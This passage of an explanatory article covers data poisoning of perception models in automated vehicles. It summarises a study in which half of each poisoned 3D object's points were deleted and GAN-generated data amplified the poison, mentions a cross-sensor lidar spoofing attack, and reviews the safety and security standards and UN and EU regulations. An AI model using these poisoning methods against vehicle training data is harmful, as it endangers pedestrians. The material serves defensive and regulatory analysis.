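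Severity also depends on the rule for combining the systems. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian must fool both systems if the car brakes when either detects the pedestrian, but only one if the car brakes only when both do. The first rule also makes the car brake for every false alarm from either system, so carmakers can't simply choose it.

Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that they are right. Gupta and Passerone cite an attack on trained models that deceives combined camera and lidar systems with false lidar data that is consistent with the camera image. The researchers tested it on five models that combined the sensors at three different stages, including tracking. Training on consistently wrong labels could have a similar effect, although this experiment didn't test that.

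ISO 26262 lets engineers meet an ASIL D requirement with two systems that each meet the less demanding ASIL B requirements, but only if they show that the two are sufficiently independent. They usually check for a shared power supply, processor or piece of software. They should also check for a shared dataset, labelling firm or pretrained model.

The best independent check on a trained model may be a system that doesn't learn from labels. A simple radar brake can use hand-written rules to react to any solid object in the car's path, whatever its class. It causes more false alarms and may miss a person standing beside a parked car, but poisoned labels can't make it ignore pedestrians.

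### An estimate of the effect on driving decisions

Few researchers have tried to trace the effect of poisoned data from a dataset to a vehicle's decisions. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) estimated a 4% probability that poisoned data would affect decision making, or 13% if the developer had used the data to generate new training examples.

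Developers generate extra training examples because 3D data is expensive to collect. Some earlier studies, mostly of 2D images, suggested that generated data weakens poison, because the generator reproduces the most common features of the original data, which are usually clean. Lazrag and colleagues tested whether this also holds for 3D shapes. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network creates artificial objects and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

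The researchers assumed an attacker who can add damaged examples to a public dataset but leaves the labels correct and knows nothing about the developer's model. They used two classes of object from ModelNet, a collection of 3D computer models, with 1,500 training and 300 test objects per class. They poisoned objects in only one class, the target class, by deleting half of each poisoned object's points at random, and raised the poisoning rate in steps from 0% to 40%. If the rate is a share of that class, 40% means 600 objects, or a fifth of the whole training set.

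In the first experiment, the researchers trained a classifier directly on these objects. In the second, they trained the GAN on the target class, including the poisoned objects, then trained the classifier on the objects the GAN generated. The training sets were the same size, the test objects were always clean, and they repeated each experiment five times.

In this study, the attack success rate is the number of additional target objects that the classifier missed after poisoning, divided by all 600 test objects. Only half of those objects belong to the target class, so the rate can't exceed 50%. Doubling it gives the share of target objects missed because of the attack, which is easier to interpret.

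| Training objects | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Share of target class newly missed | Estimated effect on decision making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 1.2% | 2% | 1% |
| Original | 40% | 5.8% | 12% | 4% |
| Generated | 10% | 6.4% | 13% | 5% |
| Generated | 20% | 12% | 24% | 9% |
| Generated | 40% | 17.6% | 35% | 13% |

Generating new objects made the poison about three times as effective at the 40% poisoning rate. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 with original objects and 0.79 with generated ones. Even with generated objects, the attack in this study fell far short of its goal of reducing the classifier to random guessing.

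Lazrag and colleagues think the GAN reinforces features shared by clean and poisoned objects. A simpler possible explanation is that the damage spreads to all the examples in the class. At a 40% poisoning rate, 60% of the original target objects are still intact, but every generated object comes from a network trained partly on damaged ones.

To estimate the effect on driving, the researchers drew a graph of a vehicle's parts and functions. Arrows lead from the training data and sensors through functions such as pedestrian detection to processes such as decision making, and each arrow has a probability that a fault will pass along it. They entered the attack success rate at the start and calculated how much of it would reach the end.

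The result, in the last column of the table, is always between about 70% and 85% of the attack success rate, so the graph does little more than multiply the classifier's errors by a nearly constant factor. That factor depends on the strength of the graph's links, and weaker links would have produced a smaller effect from the same classifier. Experts set the values for links between functions and processes by hand, while the researchers derived those between the vehicle's parts from nuScenes.

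The graph also leaves out speed, distance, braking and any second sensor that might give a different reading. The 13% is the estimated chance that a poor classification disturbs a decision, which could differ greatly from the chance of a collision. An engineer couldn't use it to choose an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which depends on the injury and on who can prevent it.

Another limitation is that the ModelNet objects are computer-drawn shapes, complete from every side. A lidar records only the side of an object that faces it, and a distant pedestrian may produce just a few points. Driving scans already contain many incomplete objects, so deleting half the points might do less harm to a detector trained on them. It might also do more harm, if it left almost nothing of a distant pedestrian. The study is useful evidence that generated data can amplify poison in one simple setting,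 but its percentages don't apply to a real car.

### Standards that divide the work by cause

The ASIL of a hazard doesn't depend on its cause, but the standard that engineers use to prevent it often does. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a crashed computer, but a model that misses pedestrians because of its training data may be running as designed.

ISO 21448 covers failures in which nothing is broken but the function isn't good enough, for example when low sun blinds a camera. It excludes deliberate attacks. Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that cause dangerous behaviour, improve the system, and test it on the road and in simulation until many unknown dangers are unlikely to remain. The standard includes guidance on machine learning, where gaps in the training data are an obvious cause of poor performance.

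ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals most directly with training data. It covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and treats a dataset much like a safety-related component. Developers specify what the data must contain, check whether it does, and track later changes. In the dusk example, they would specify how many correctly labelled pedestrians at dusk the dataset needs and then count them. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before its members have agreed on a full standard.

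ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, covers attacks. Under it, engineers list what an attacker could damage, estimate the harm, and rate how difficult each attack would be. A developer can include the training data in this list, with the labelling firm and the download site as routes an attacker could use. Customers and suppliers must also agree on who is responsible for each security task.

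The risk rating in ISO/SAE 21434 depends on the attacker, unlike an ASIL under ISO 26262. The sceptics' argument that outsiders rarely have access to training data can therefore lower the risk rating but does not affect the ASIL. An engineer can consistently consider an attack on the pedestrian labels unlikely and still assign ASIL D to a missed pedestrian.

The division between safety and security standards works badly when nobody knows why the data is wrong. Missing pedestrian labels fall under ISO 21448 if the labeller was careless, but under ISO/SAE 21434 if the labeller left them out on purpose. If a company's safety and security teams each expect the other to check purchased data, neither may check it.

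Carmakers aren't legally required to follow these standards, although regulators often accept them as evidence of good practice. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, and in the European Union it has covered all new cars since July 2024. A carmaker must show that it manages cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from its suppliers. This duty could extend to risks from a supplier of labelled recordings, but the regulation contains no specific test for training data. Alagarswamy and colleagues concluded in 2023 that neither Regulation 155 nor ISO 26262 addressed the weaknesses specific to AI.

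### New approval rules for automated vehicles

The UN's vehicle forum approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems, provisionally numbered 185, on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald reports that the countries present voted for it unanimously. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 62 countries in the 1958 agreement that governs such rules six months to object. The regulation enters into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them, at least 13, do so.

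The forum adopted matching rules under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. These rules don't apply automatically. *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country must first try to bring them into its own law and notify the forum if it can't.

Manufacturers of automated vehicles will have to run a safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and monitor them after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle can drive safely. The rules aim to set common safety requirements and a shared validation method instead of fragmented national rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear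 the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

NHTSA's list of what the draft covers has no separate entry for training data. A manufacturer would presumably address training data in the safety case, where an assessor could ask how the company knows its labels are correct. How hard the assessor presses that question may matter more than the regulation's wording. The rules cover only vehicles that drive themselves, so the driver-assistance system in the example remains under Regulation 171.

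Rules specifically about data may follow. In September 2025, WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed guidance on assessing datasets for automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). The group that wrote the new regulation has also asked for permission to amend it and, GlobalAutoRegs reports, expects to finish its final drafts by January 2029.

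UN guidance already discourages carmakers from quietly changing a model after approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises advice that manufacturers should validate and assess AI systems before using them on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a newer, more detailed document counts a retrained model as a new version in safety systems that need approval, and the manufacturer must validate and assess it again before sending it to vehicles.

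### How far the EU AI Act reaches cars

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most explicit legal duties on poisoned data, but most of them don't apply directly to cars. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper article, describes the two main provisions. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk AI to control how they collect their data and where it comes from. Article 15(5) requires their systems to resist attempts to manipulate the training data.

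Article 10 covers data collection, labelling and cleaning, and requires developers to look for gaps in the data. Article 15 names data poisoning and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to it "where appropriate". It also covers tampering with pretrained models, which the developer may have downloaded from someone else.

However, Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including those on approving motor vehicles, from most of the Act. For the AI in a car's safety systems, only the rule that classifies it as high-risk and a few final provisions apply. Those provisions amend the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 15, into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Until it does so, those articles don't bind the maker of the robotaxi.

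Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the amendments to vehicle law apply from 2 August 2026 and the classification rule for safety components applies from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the second date to August 2028 at the latest. Articles 10 and 15 will not become directly binding on carmakers on either date.

A robotaxi maker in Europe has to satisfy the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to the text on EUR-Lex, authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, as well as its validation results, particularly those from simulation. Simulation would not expose a detector's failure to detect objects at dusk if the software gave the planner a perfect list of objects instead of running the detector on realistic sensor data.

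The Act separately classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic. If a city used the corrupted model in a roadside system that holds cars at a red light while pedestrians cross, Articles 10 and 15 would apply directly once the rules for such systems took effect. Because of the exemption, they would apply to the same model in a robotaxi only through vehicle law. In the photo-sorting tool, the model would normally not count as high-risk.
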